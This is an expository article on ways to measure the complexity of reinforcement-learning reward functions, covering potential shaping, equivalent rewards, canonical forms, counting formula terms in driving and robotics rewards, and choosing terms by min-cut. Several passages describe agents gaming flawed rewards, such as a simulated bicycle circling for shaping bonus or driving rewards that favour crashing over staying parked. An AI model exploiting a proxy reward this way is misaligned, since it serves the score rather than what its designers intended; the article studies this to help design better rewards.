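# Ways of measuring the complexity of a reward function

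## Reward functions and what it could mean for one to be complex

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each action and changes its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. A reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. In chess, it might give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. For a robot learning to walk, it might give an amount proportional to the distance the robot moves forward in each time step. Engineers write some reward functions by hand and fit others to data on human preferences.

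Researchers do not always mean the same thing when they call a reward function simple or complex. They may be referring to the number of terms in a formula, the length of the shortest description, how rarely the reward is nonzero, or what remains after removing differences that cannot affect behaviour. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd, writing about complexity in general, thought it would take many separate quantities to cover everything people mean by the word. For reward functions, these measures give different results even in an example with five states.

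### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, described in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, and arrives in a next state s′. This step is called a transition. The dynamics are the probabilities of arriving in each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything about the past that affects them. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition.

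The agent's aim is a large return, which is the sum of the rewards along a run, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and rewards in the distant future count for more as γ approaches 1. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a run never ends. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

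A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability. When chance plays a part, one compares policies by their expected return, the average over everything that might happen. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state. A finite Markov decision process always has at least one optimal policy, but some have too many states for an exact solution. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, and agents in problems of that size use approximately good policies instead.

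### A corridor with four rewards

A small corridor illustrates these terms. It has five states in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in state 0 and has two actions, moving one state left or one state right. Moving left in state 0 leaves it where it is. State 4 is absorbing, meaning that neither action leads out of it. The dynamics are deterministic, and γ is 0.9.

Here are four reward functions for this corridor:

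- Sparse pays 1 for the step from state 3 to state 4, and 0 otherwise.
- Shaped is Sparse plus 0.9s′ − s, where s and s′ are the numbers of the two states. The added part is a case of potential shaping, a kind of change to a reward that leaves the ordering of policies as it was.
- Progress-only pays 1 for every step that moves right. It has no penalty for moving back, which leaves it open to gaming.
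- Left-end pays 1 for staying in state 0.

Since each action in each state has only one possible result, ten numbers are enough to write down each reward.

| State | Action | Next state | Sparse | Shaped | Progress-only | Left-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | left | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
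| 2 | left | 1 | 0 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | left | 2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | left | 4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | right | 4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

### Code, function, equivalence class, task

In the table, Shaped is more complex than Sparse in some senses but not in others. We could be comparing the code that computes the reward, the function that the code computes, the equivalence class that the function belongs to, or the whole task that the reward and the dynamics make up together.

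Different programs can compute the same reward function. One programmer might write Progress-only as "1 if s′ is greater than s, otherwise 0", and another as a longer list of ten cases. Ordinarily, this difference cannot matter to the agent. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) observe that someone has to program the reward even for a robot in the real world, but that the agent usually gets the result as a black box. It can obtain the reward for its current situation but has no access to the structure behind it. They built agents that do have access to that structure, and these needed less experience to learn. So the form of the code can matter to learning, but only for an agent designed to read it.

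The reward function is a column of the table. Whether a reward is mostly zeros depends on this column and on how often each transition occurs, not on the program's length. By this standard, the remark about Shaped looks right, since its column contains many different numbers while the column for Sparse contains a single 1.

An equivalence class is a set of reward functions that one treats as the same because they rank policies alike. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the reward distance EPIC, counts two rewards as equivalent when multiplication by a positive number and potential shaping turn one into the other. Such rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the dynamics. Sparse and Shaped differ as functions on nine of the ten rows, but they belong to the same equivalence class, so any measure of the complexity of the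 class gives both the same value.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) borrows the distinction between form and meaning from linguistics. Abel and Ho take the meaning of a reward function to be the preferences over policies that it expresses. Eating out less and cooking at home more are goals that differ in form but are close in meaning, and one may still be easier to plan with. Potential shaping, in their terms, changes a reward function's form and keeps its meaning. They treat representational complexity as a property of form, and illustrate this with a driver's mental map, which yields the same route with or without the bike paths. This seems right, but one could still measure the complexity of a class of reward functions with the same meaning, by measuring either a fixed representative or the simplest member. Abel and Ho also remark that questions of description length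 have been somewhat absent from accounts of preferences.

Complexity could also refer to the whole task, which can be hard even when its reward function is simple. The reward in chess fits on one line, but the game is hard because of its dynamics, including the opponent, and the long delay before the reward arrives. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) compares two simulated arms that had to reach a target under the same reward formula. One arm was a single rigid link 1.65 metres long. The other had the same total length, split into links of 0.95 and 0.70 metres with a second joint between them. The two-link arm is harder to control because its joints affect each other's motion, and inspecting the reward formula would not reveal this.

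A complex reward function can also define an easy task. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a way to reward any fixed policy that picks one definite action in each state. The agent receives +1 when it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. If the policy is an arbitrary list of actions for a thousand states, the reward has no short description, because any description has to contain the list. But the agent finds out after every action whether it chose correctly, which is about as favourable as feedback gets for learning, so the task is easy apart from the need to visit all the states.

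### When no reward function exists

Measuring the complexity of a goal's reward function assumes that the goal has one. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by separating what a designer wants from the reward that conveys it to the agent. They considered only Markov rewards, which depend on single transitions and not on earlier history, and proved that some goals have no such reward.

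In one example with two states and two actions, the designer accepts only the two policies that use each action in exactly one state. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the policies that use one action everywhere are also optimal, even though the designer did not want them. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for a similar reason, because whether a step to the left is correct depends on earlier steps, which the agent's position does not record. A single wanted policy does not cause this problem, except in its choices for states that the agent never reaches.

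These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. The share of sets with such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward in a finite environment or determines that none exists. Finally, they show that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters for agents that move between environments.

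Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found the exact conditions under which a Markov reward exists. They start from preferences over histories, or over gambles between histories. The preferences must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility:

- completeness: for any two options, the preferences favour one or are indifferent;
- transitivity: they contain no cycles;
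- independence: mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice does not change the choice;
- continuity: if one option is at least as good as a second, and the second as a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second.

The fifth condition, which the authors introduced themselves, concerns time. Adding the same transition to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor specific to that transition. Many reasonable goals may fail conditions like these. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds: goals that combine several objectives, goals that involve attitudes to risk, and modal goals, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

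Adding memory to the state can often make a history-dependent reward depend only on single transitions. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch coffee and then take it to an office. Arriving at the office deserves a reward only if the agent has already collected the coffee. If the state includes a marker for which stage the agent has reached, the reward depends only on single transitions. (A finite set of markers cannot keep an unbounded count of visits to a place.) However, this moves part of the goal's complexity into the state, so a measure of the reward function alone will miss it.

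### What the measures are for

People want a measure of complexity mostly because they hope it will help them predict other things, such as learnability, which is how much experience an agent needs before it finds a good policy. They also hope to predict gaming, in which an agent scores well on the proxy reward used in training but badly on the reward its designer intended. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for taking pieces and might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game.

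The last hope concerns goal generalization, meaning which goal the agent's behaviour serves in situations unlike its training. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with three states. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. While the agent can reach A, it goes there and nobody notices the error. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

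No single number can serve all of these purposes, as Sparse and Shaped show. They have the same optimal policies, so a measure meant to reflect the goal a reward defines ought to give them the same value. But Abel and colleagues note that a reward can also leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent reach the goal. Shaped leaves them along the whole corridor, while Sparse leaves none, so a measure meant to predict learning speed must be free to give the two rewards different values. Whether a measure is correct therefore depends on what it is used for.

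Stating a measure's purpose also makes it possible to tell when the measure fails. Nkhumise and colleagues examined two published measures of task difficulty, both computed by running many neural networks with random, untrained weights and recording their returns. Policy information capacity is the amount of information the weights carry about the return, and policy-optimal information capacity is the amount they carry about whether the agent behaves optimally. A high value is supposed to indicate an easy task. With the reward formula held fixed, the first measure rated the two-link arm as easier than a one-link arm. The second rated a reward that only registers arrival at the target as easier than one that improves steadily as the arm gets closer. Both results contradict control theory or ordinary experience with training agents. The researchers suspect that the cause is the random weights,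 which rarely produce a good policy when good policies are scarce. Both measures have exact definitions and a sensible rationale, and the researchers found the fault only because they tested them on tasks whose order of difficulty they already knew.

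## Deciding which reward functions count as the same

To treat rewards such as Sparse and Shaped as the same, we need to know exactly which changes to a reward preserve the ordering of policies. Three kinds of change preserve it, and the most important is potential shaping.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add a term to a reward to help an agent learn, but the added term can change which behaviour is optimal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a simulated bicycle that receives −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, so a step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it does better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Progress-only has the same flaw. Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem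 in 1998, when their agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The designer can fix this by subtracting as much reward for going back as they add for going forward. Without discounting, the added reward must sum to zero around every loop (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Potential shaping extends this rule to any discount factor γ. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that this never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment's dynamics.

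The proof is short. At step t the added term, after discounting, is

γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ)

The first part at each step cancels the second part at the next, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero and leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return moves by the same amount and the ordering of policies stays as it was. (When γ = 1 the last term does not fade, and the theorem needs every run to end in the same absorbing state.)

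Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: no other added term is safe for every reward under all dynamics. To see why, let F be a safe term, and let the original reward be zero everywhere, so that all policies are optimal. F cannot depend on the action, because if two actions both led from s to s′ and F paid more for one of them, the other would stop being optimal. Now pick any state b, and let W(s) be the discounted total of F along a run that jumps from s to b and stays there. Suppose that one action in s leads straight to b and another leads to b by way of s′. Both are optimal under the zero reward, so F has to give the two routes the same total:

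W(s) = F(s, s′) + γW(s′)

Therefore F(s, s′) = W(s) − γW(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −W.

This argument needs dynamics in which the agent can jump between any two states, and designers usually know that theirs cannot. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) treat the shaping term as a discounted version of a gradient, the change in height between two points on a hill. They show that shaping is still the only safe addition when some transitions are impossible, as long as, whenever a state has two possible next states, different actions can lead to them. The corridor and ordinary grids meet this condition.

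The converse concerns terms that can be added to any reward. Two particular rewards may rank policies the same way for other reasons, as Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, only one action in one state gives any reward. The first reward function gives 1 if the action leads to state 1 and 0.5 if it leads to state 2, and the second swaps the two amounts. Under any dynamics, both rank policies by how often they take that action, even though shaping and scaling cannot turn one function into the other.

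### Two ways to get shaping wrong

Shaped uses the potential Φ(s) = s. The agent starts in state 0, where the potential is 0, so every policy should have exactly the same return under Sparse and Shaped. Under Sparse, always moving right earns 0.9³ = 0.729. Under Shaped, the first four steps earn

0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.7 + 0.729 × 1.6 = 3.3534

The agent then stays in state 4 and receives −0.4 on every step forever, which has a discounted value of −0.4 × 0.6561/0.1 = −2.6244 at the start. The sum is 0.729.

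Training code often ends a run when the agent reaches the goal, so the −0.4 is never applied and the agent keeps the 3.3534. In this corridor the error is harmless, because it has the same effect on returns as multiplying Sparse by 4.6. But suppose a third action in state 0 led through a door to another absorbing state, with potential 0, and gave a reward of 2 once. Under Sparse the door is the better choice, because 2 is more than 0.729. With the −0.4 missing, the agent prefers to walk right, because 3.3534 is more than 2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by requiring Φ = 0 in terminal states. The step into state 4 then gives 1 + 0 − 3 = −2, later steps give 0, and the return is again 0.729.

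The other mistake is to compute the shaping with one discount factor and train with another. If an agent trains on Shaped with γ = 0.99, the −0.4 per step in state 4 counts for far more. Moving right at every step then earns about −34.5, while pressing left forever in state 0 earns 0, so the term meant to guide the agent to the goal keeps it away.

Skalse and Abate show that this sensitivity is general in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour. If the inference method cannot detect shaping, and the standard methods cannot, then a wrong γ can produce a reward with the wrong optimal policies in any environment where actions affect what happens next. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to any discount factor later used to judge the policies. These results count a reward as correct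 only if its optimal policies are exactly right. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct γ to give nearly correct policies, but the corridor example is a reason not to rely on this, since 0.9 and 0.99 look close.

### Scaling and redistribution

The second safe change is multiplying the reward by a positive number. This multiplies every return by the same number, so the ordering of policies stays the same.

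The third transformation, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward for each state and action. Suppose the floor near the goal is slippery, so that a step right from state 3 succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Sparse gives 1 for arriving, so the expected reward for the step is 0.8. A reward function that gives 4 for slipping and nothing for arriving has the same expected reward, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the two rank all policies alike. S′-redistribution also allows any reward for transitions that never happen, such as a jump from state 0 to state 3.

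Unlike shaping, redistribution is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies only while the dynamics stay fixed. If the floor dries, the second reward is always zero and every policy becomes equally good. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards inferred from data that cannot be used to tell a reward from its redistributed versions. They prove that for every state and action whose dynamics change, the expected value of the inferred reward in the new environment could be any number.

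Skalse and Abate proved that the list is complete. In a fixed environment where the agent can reach every state, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turn one into the other. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is a sum of these visit counts, weighted by the expected rewards. If two of these sums rank all policies the same way, they can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The factor is scaling, and shaping and redistribution account for all other differences between the rewards.

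### What one wants from the reward

Which changes to a reward function are safe depends on how it is used. Someone who only needs an optimal policy can allow more changes than someone who needs to preserve the ordering of policies, and someone who uses the reward to model human judgements can allow fewer. Skalse and colleagues worked out the safe changes for many uses. The table gives some of their results, together with Skalse and Abate's result for the ordering of policies.

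| What one computes from the reward | Changes that leave it as it was |
|---|---|
| Expected return after each action in each state | S′-redistribution |
| A policy that makes mistakes, but fewer when they cost more | Shaping, S′-redistribution |
| The ordering of all policies | Shaping, S′-redistribution, positive scaling |
| The set of optimal policies | Any change after which the same actions are optimal in every state |
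| A person's error-prone comparisons of short clips | Changes to impossible transitions |
| A person's error-prone comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; changes to transitions the agent can never reach |

In the second row, the policy chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with how good the action is. Scaling up the rewards changes this policy because it widens the differences in value between actions and so makes mistakes rarer.

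The results for comparisons matter because many systems learn rewards from people's judgements of pairs of clips. Shaping cancels out over a whole run but not over a clip, because a clip can stop anywhere. Sparse gives 0 for both a step from state 0 to state 1 and the step back, while Shaped gives 0.9 and −1. A person who judges clips by progress will therefore teach the system a shaped reward, even if they ultimately care only about reaching the goal.

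With enough data, the rate at which people contradict themselves in these comparisons also shows how large a difference in reward is. If people never made mistakes, their comparisons would show only the order of the options. In some environments that is not enough to find an optimal policy, because choosing between gambles requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another.

### How many numbers are left

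With n states and m actions, a reward function has n²m entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Redistribution leaves only the expected reward for each state and action, which is nm numbers. Shaping removes n more, one for each value of Φ, and leaves n(m − 1). Scaling removes one more, since only the proportions between the remaining numbers matter. For the corridor, the count goes from 50 to 10 to 5 to 4. The table of four rewards already reflects the first reduction, because it leaves out the 40 transitions that cannot happen.

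For an agent that has only one action, the formula n(m − 1) gives zero. This makes sense because the agent has nothing to decide, so all rewards are equivalent.

If only the set of optimal policies matters, there are far fewer possibilities, because reward functions differ only in which actions are best in each state. Skalse and Abate count (2ᵐ − 1)ⁿ cases for m actions and n states. The corridor has two actions and five states, which gives 3⁵ = 243 cases, so eight bits are enough to identify one.

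These counts depend only on the environment, so they are the same for Sparse as for the most convoluted reward on the same corridor. They give the size of the space of rewards. To tell whether one reward is simpler than another, we have to look at their values, which requires choosing a representative of each equivalence class.

One method uses a baseline policy's expected return from each state as Φ. After this shaping, the baseline's action always has reward 0. The other action's reward is the return the agent gains or loses by taking that action once and then going back to the baseline. This is one of the canonical forms that *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses to measure distances between reward functions. The next table applies the method to the corridor, first with "always right" as the baseline and then with "always left". Each entry is the reward for the action that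 the baseline does not take.

| State | Sparse or Shaped, baseline right | Left-end, baseline right | Sparse or Shaped, baseline left | Left-end, baseline left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.073 | 1 | 0 | −1.9 |
| 1 | −0.154 | 0 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 2 | −0.171 | 0 | 0 | −1.539 |
| 3 | −0.19 | 0 | 1 | −7.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sparse and Shaped always get the same column, as they should. But with "always right" as the baseline, Sparse has four non-zero numbers and Left-end has one, while with "always left", Sparse has one and Left-end has four. A canonical form reliably tests whether two rewards are equivalent (up to scale), but counting its non-zero entries mostly measures how well the reward suits the baseline.

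Jenner and colleagues offer a canonical form that needs no baseline policy. They take the reward with the smallest sum of squares among all those that shaping can produce, which is unique once the weight on each transition is chosen. It uses only transitions that can occur and can be found by solving a set of linear equations. For Sparse, with equal weights on the ten rows, the result gives about 0.08 for each step in state 4, 0.02 for the step into it, and −0.02 or −0.03 on each of the other seven rows. This form is usable, but it is not simpler than Sparse, because none of its ten entries is zero.

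### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

Another approach is to say what "simple" means first and then look for the simplest member of the class. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, did this to help people read rewards that a machine has learned. They choose a cost that is low for rewards that are easy to read, and minimise it over all potentials:

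complexity of R = the lowest cost of R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), over all functions Φ

They don't use the name "complexity", but the lowest cost is a natural definition of it because it gives equivalent rewards the same value. In small environments they store a separate Φ(s) for each state, and in larger ones Φ is a small neural network or a linear function. In both cases gradient descent gradually adjusts Φ to lower the cost. The method only needs to evaluate the original reward, so it works regardless of how a system computes or learned that reward.

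Jenner and Gleave tried two cost functions. The sparsity cost is the average size of the reward, measured as either |R| or log(1 + |R|). Counting the non-zero rewards would be more direct, but gradient descent cannot minimise a count, and a learned reward is rarely exactly zero anywhere. The smoothness cost applies the same two formulas to the difference between the rewards of successive steps, so it is low when the reward changes little. They regard a low value of either cost as sufficient but not necessary for a reward to be readable, and suggest showing people the reward that minimises each.

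On the corridor, the average absolute reward over the ten rows is 0.1 for Sparse and 0.81 for Shaped. Starting from Shaped, the search can reach a reward with an even lower average than Sparse. Setting Φ(4) = −1.11 and Φ = 0 elsewhere turns Sparse, which rewards only reaching the goal, into a function that gives 0.11 for every step in state 4, the goal itself, and zero otherwise. Its average is 0.022, and no other potential gives a lower one, even though the new function has two non-zero entries and Sparse has one. The logarithmic cost is also lower for the new function, at 0.021 compared with 0.069 for Sparse. The lowest cost is a well-defined property of the class, but it inherits any oddities of the chosen cost function.

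Jenner and Gleave leave positive scaling out of their equivalence because their plots can show rewards of any size. Leaving it out matters more for a measure of complexity, because otherwise multiplying a reward by a tiny number would push either cost function towards zero. But if scaling is not allowed, doubling a reward doubles its average absolute value, so two rewards need a common scale before they can be compared.

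Their first experiments used 10 by 10 grids. One reward was 1 at a goal square in the corner and 0 everywhere else. They disguised it with three kinds of shaping, based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random numbers. The search recovered something close to the original from all three. It also worked for a reward that favoured a particular diagonal path to the goal, which is more impressive because that reward is not sparse.

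They then turned to mountain car, a standard test problem with continuous positions and speeds. It has infinitely many transitions, so they plotted the reward over time while an expert policy drove the car. With the logarithmic costs, the search recovered the original reward, up to a constant, from two simple kinds of shaping. With a more complicated kind, it made the reward much simpler but did not remove all of the shaping.

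Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some on artificial comparisons between clips and others on demonstrations by an expert policy. In the grids, the rewards learned from comparisons were still noisy after the search, and the goal square was only somewhat easier to see. The rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. In mountain car, the search made the learned rewards noticeably simpler, especially when the comparisons came from a shaped reward, but some noise remained.

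Jenner and Gleave conclude that most of the remaining noise is error in what the systems learned, rather than a failure to find the right potential, because the same search had cleaned up the hand-made shaped rewards. No potential can remove this error, since the learned reward is not equivalent to the true one. If they are right, the method can help diagnose faulty learning as well as make rewards easier to read, because a reward that ought to be simple but stays complicated after the search has probably been learned incorrectly. A wider equivalence that includes S′-redistribution might remove more of the noise, but the resulting reward could then have different optimal policies when the dynamics change.

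### What the search throws away

Equivalent rewards can still differ in how quickly an agent finds a good policy, and Jenner and Gleave name this as a limitation of their method. A learning algorithm that stops short of the optimum may learn different policies from the original and simplified rewards.

Many agents keep a running estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaped rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without shaping whose estimates start at the potential. Shaping is thus a form of prior knowledge, and removing it resets the agent's initial estimates.

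The best potential to supply is the optimal return from each state. As Klassen notes, the optimal return under the shaped reward is then zero everywhere, which makes learning easy. The corridor table has an example in the column for Sparse with the "always right" baseline. That policy is optimal for Sparse, so the column shows Sparse shaped by its own optimal return. In states 0 to 3, moving right gives a reward of 0 and moving left gives less, so the agent can choose correctly by looking only at the next reward. By contrast, the reward function that minimises the sparsity cost is zero until the agent has reached state 4, so an agent that trains on it has to find the goal by chance.

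## Counting the terms of a written reward function

Engineers rarely specify a reward as a table with one number for each transition. They write a formula, often a weighted sum:

R(s, a, s′) = w₁r₁(s, a, s′) + w₂r₂(s, a, s′) + … + wₙrₙ(s, a, s′)

Each rᵢ is a term, such as the distance a robot has covered or the energy it has used, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the term counts. People who call a reward complex often mean only that this sum has many terms.

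### What to count

Four numbers describe a reward of this form:

- terms: the number n of components in the sum;
- free weights: n − 1, because only the proportions between the weights matter;
- thresholds: fixed numbers inside the terms, such as a speed limit;
- conditions: tests that switch a term on or off, such as "if the car has hit something".

Sparse, Progress-only and Left-end each have one term, no free weights, no thresholds and one condition, although the first rewards reaching the goal, the second can be gamed by an agent, and the third rewards never leaving the start.

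The counts for Shaped depend on how one writes the formula, even though all four versions below give the same reward for any given transition in the corridor.

| Way of writing Shaped | Terms | Free weights | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse + (0.9s′ − s), with the bracket as one term | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse + 0.9s′ − s | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sparse + 0.9(s′ − s) − 0.1s | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A separate amount for each non-zero row | 9 | 8 | 9 |

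The third version looks like a reward for progress with a small penalty for being far along the corridor, but no one would describe the first version that way. Counting terms therefore measures the code rather than the function or the task. Removing the potential shaping would reduce the count to the single term of Sparse. The count measures how many numbers a designer has to choose after settling on a formula.

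### A driving reward, term by term

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, and lists every term of the rewards in ten of them. One of those ten papers, by the developers of the driving simulator CARLA, uses a reward with five terms, each measuring a change since the previous time step.

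| Change in | Weight | Outcome or guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled along the shortest route, in metres | 1 | Outcome |
| Speed, in km/h | 0.05 | Guidance, since speed matters mainly for arriving sooner |
| Collision damage, from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 | Outcome |
| Share of the car that is on the sidewalk | −2 | Arguably an outcome, since driving there is illegal and endangers people |
| Share of the car that is in the opposite lane | −2 | Guidance, since a good driver sometimes has to go around an obstacle |

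The last column follows a rule that Knox and colleagues take from the standard textbooks: a reward should measure what the designer wants to achieve, not how to achieve it. They explicitly classify the opposite-lane term as guidance, and the other labels are based on the same rule.

This reward has five terms, four free weights, and no thresholds or conditions. But the weights are hard to interpret without the units. If damage runs from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues describe it, wrecking the car lowers the reward by 0.00002, which is as much as driving 0.02 millimetres adds. The collision term would then have almost no effect on the reward, even though it counts as one of the five terms.

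Without discounting, the changes in each quantity add up to its final value minus its starting value. A car that drives onto the sidewalk therefore loses 2 and regains 2 when it leaves. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful one-kilometre drive earns 1,003, a drive that ends in a crash halfway earns 501, and a parked car earns 0, so crashing earns more than not setting out. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven had the same fault.

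A short reward made up entirely of outcomes can also have bad weights. Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross intersections with three terms: −0.01 for each time step, −10 for a collision and 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for success. Driving and staying put are equally good when the probability of success p satisfies

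−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if nearly one attempt in six ends in a crash. On a route of about 20 metres, that is one collision every 110 metres.

Some terms don't affect how a reward function ranks policies. A highway reward by Huegle and colleagues gives 1 for every time step, subtracts a penalty for deviating from the desired speed, and subtracts 0.01 for each lane change. The task never ends and γ is 0.99, so the first term adds exactly 100 to every policy's return, and the reward effectively has two terms.

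Eight of the ten rewards have between three and five terms. Knox and colleagues name eight kinds of outcome that matter in driving, including fuel use, wear on the car and the passengers' experience. They also judge that 13 of the 19 papers used at least one term for guidance. A low count may therefore mean that the designer left out outcomes that matter, which is one cause of gaming.

### Weights that an algorithm sets

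A reward function can have many weights that no one has to choose. In *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025), a team from Sony trained a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from a random pose. They first wrote five reward functions with two terms each. One term measured how close the joints were to the upright pose, and each function measured this differently. The other term was a penalty of 1 for falling over. None of the five got the robot into the upright pose.

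The team then replaced the reward with constraints:

- at the end, each hip angle is within 0.001 radians of its target and each knee position within 0.001 metres, which makes 12 constraints for six legs;
- the robot does not fall over;
- its body does not touch the floor;
- no hip joint turns faster than 2 radians per second;
- at the end, its body is level, with a tolerance of 0.01.

The learning algorithm attaches a weight to each constraint. It raises the weight while the robot violates the constraint and lowers it towards zero when the robot satisfies the constraint by a margin. The robot learned to stand up with this method, in simulation and in the real world.

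The agent still maximises a weighted sum, but the sum now has at least 16 terms instead of two. By the count of terms, the reward that worked is much more complex than those that failed. But the engineers chose thresholds rather than weights, and thresholds are easier to justify because most are in physical units. The experiment does not prove that the automatic weights were the reason the reward worked, because the constraints also cover things the two-term rewards left out, such as contact with the floor. Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that every hand-written reward would have failed.

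### Finding the cheapest set of terms

Terms can overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, and so penalises collision damage to the car twice. But neither penalty is redundant, because collisions also hurt people and repair costs also include wear from rough driving.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) treats the choice of terms as a graph problem. The designer lists variables they could measure, draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and marks the ones the reward has to account for. Each variable also has a cost, which might reflect how hard it is to measure. A selection of variables covers a variable if it includes that variable or covers all of its direct causes. If a variable has no causes in the graph, a selection covers it only by including it.

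Here is a small example with made-up costs:

| Variable | Cost | Direct causes | Must be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | none | no |
| Following distance | 3 | none | no |
| Hard braking | 1 | none | no |
| Collisions | 3 | speed, following distance | no |
| Injuries | 6 | collisions | yes |
| Repair bill | 2 | collisions, hard braking | yes |

Selecting injuries and the repair bill themselves has a cost of 8. Speed, following distance and hard braking have a combined cost of 6, and collisions and the repair bill have a combined cost of 5. The lowest-cost selection is collisions and hard braking, at 4. It also removes the overlap, since the reward now counts each collision once.

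We can check that no valid selection has a lower total cost by treating each variable as a pipe whose capacity is its cost. Water enters at the variables that have no causes and leaves at the ones that the reward must cover. One unit can flow through hard braking to the repair bill. Two units can flow through speed and one through following distance, which fills the collisions pipe, and all three continue to injuries, for a total flow of 4. Shi and Knox prove that a selection is valid exactly when it blocks every route through the graph, so each unit of water has to pass through a selected pipe, and no valid selection can cost less than 4. This is an instance of the max-flow min-cut theorem, and standard algorithms can find the lowest-cost selection efficiently in large graphs.

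If every variable had a cost of 1, the method would find the smallest number of terms that cover everything that matters, which is two in this example. This number measures complexity better than the length of a formula does, because it stays the same when someone rewrites the formula. But it depends on which variables and arrows the designer put in the graph.

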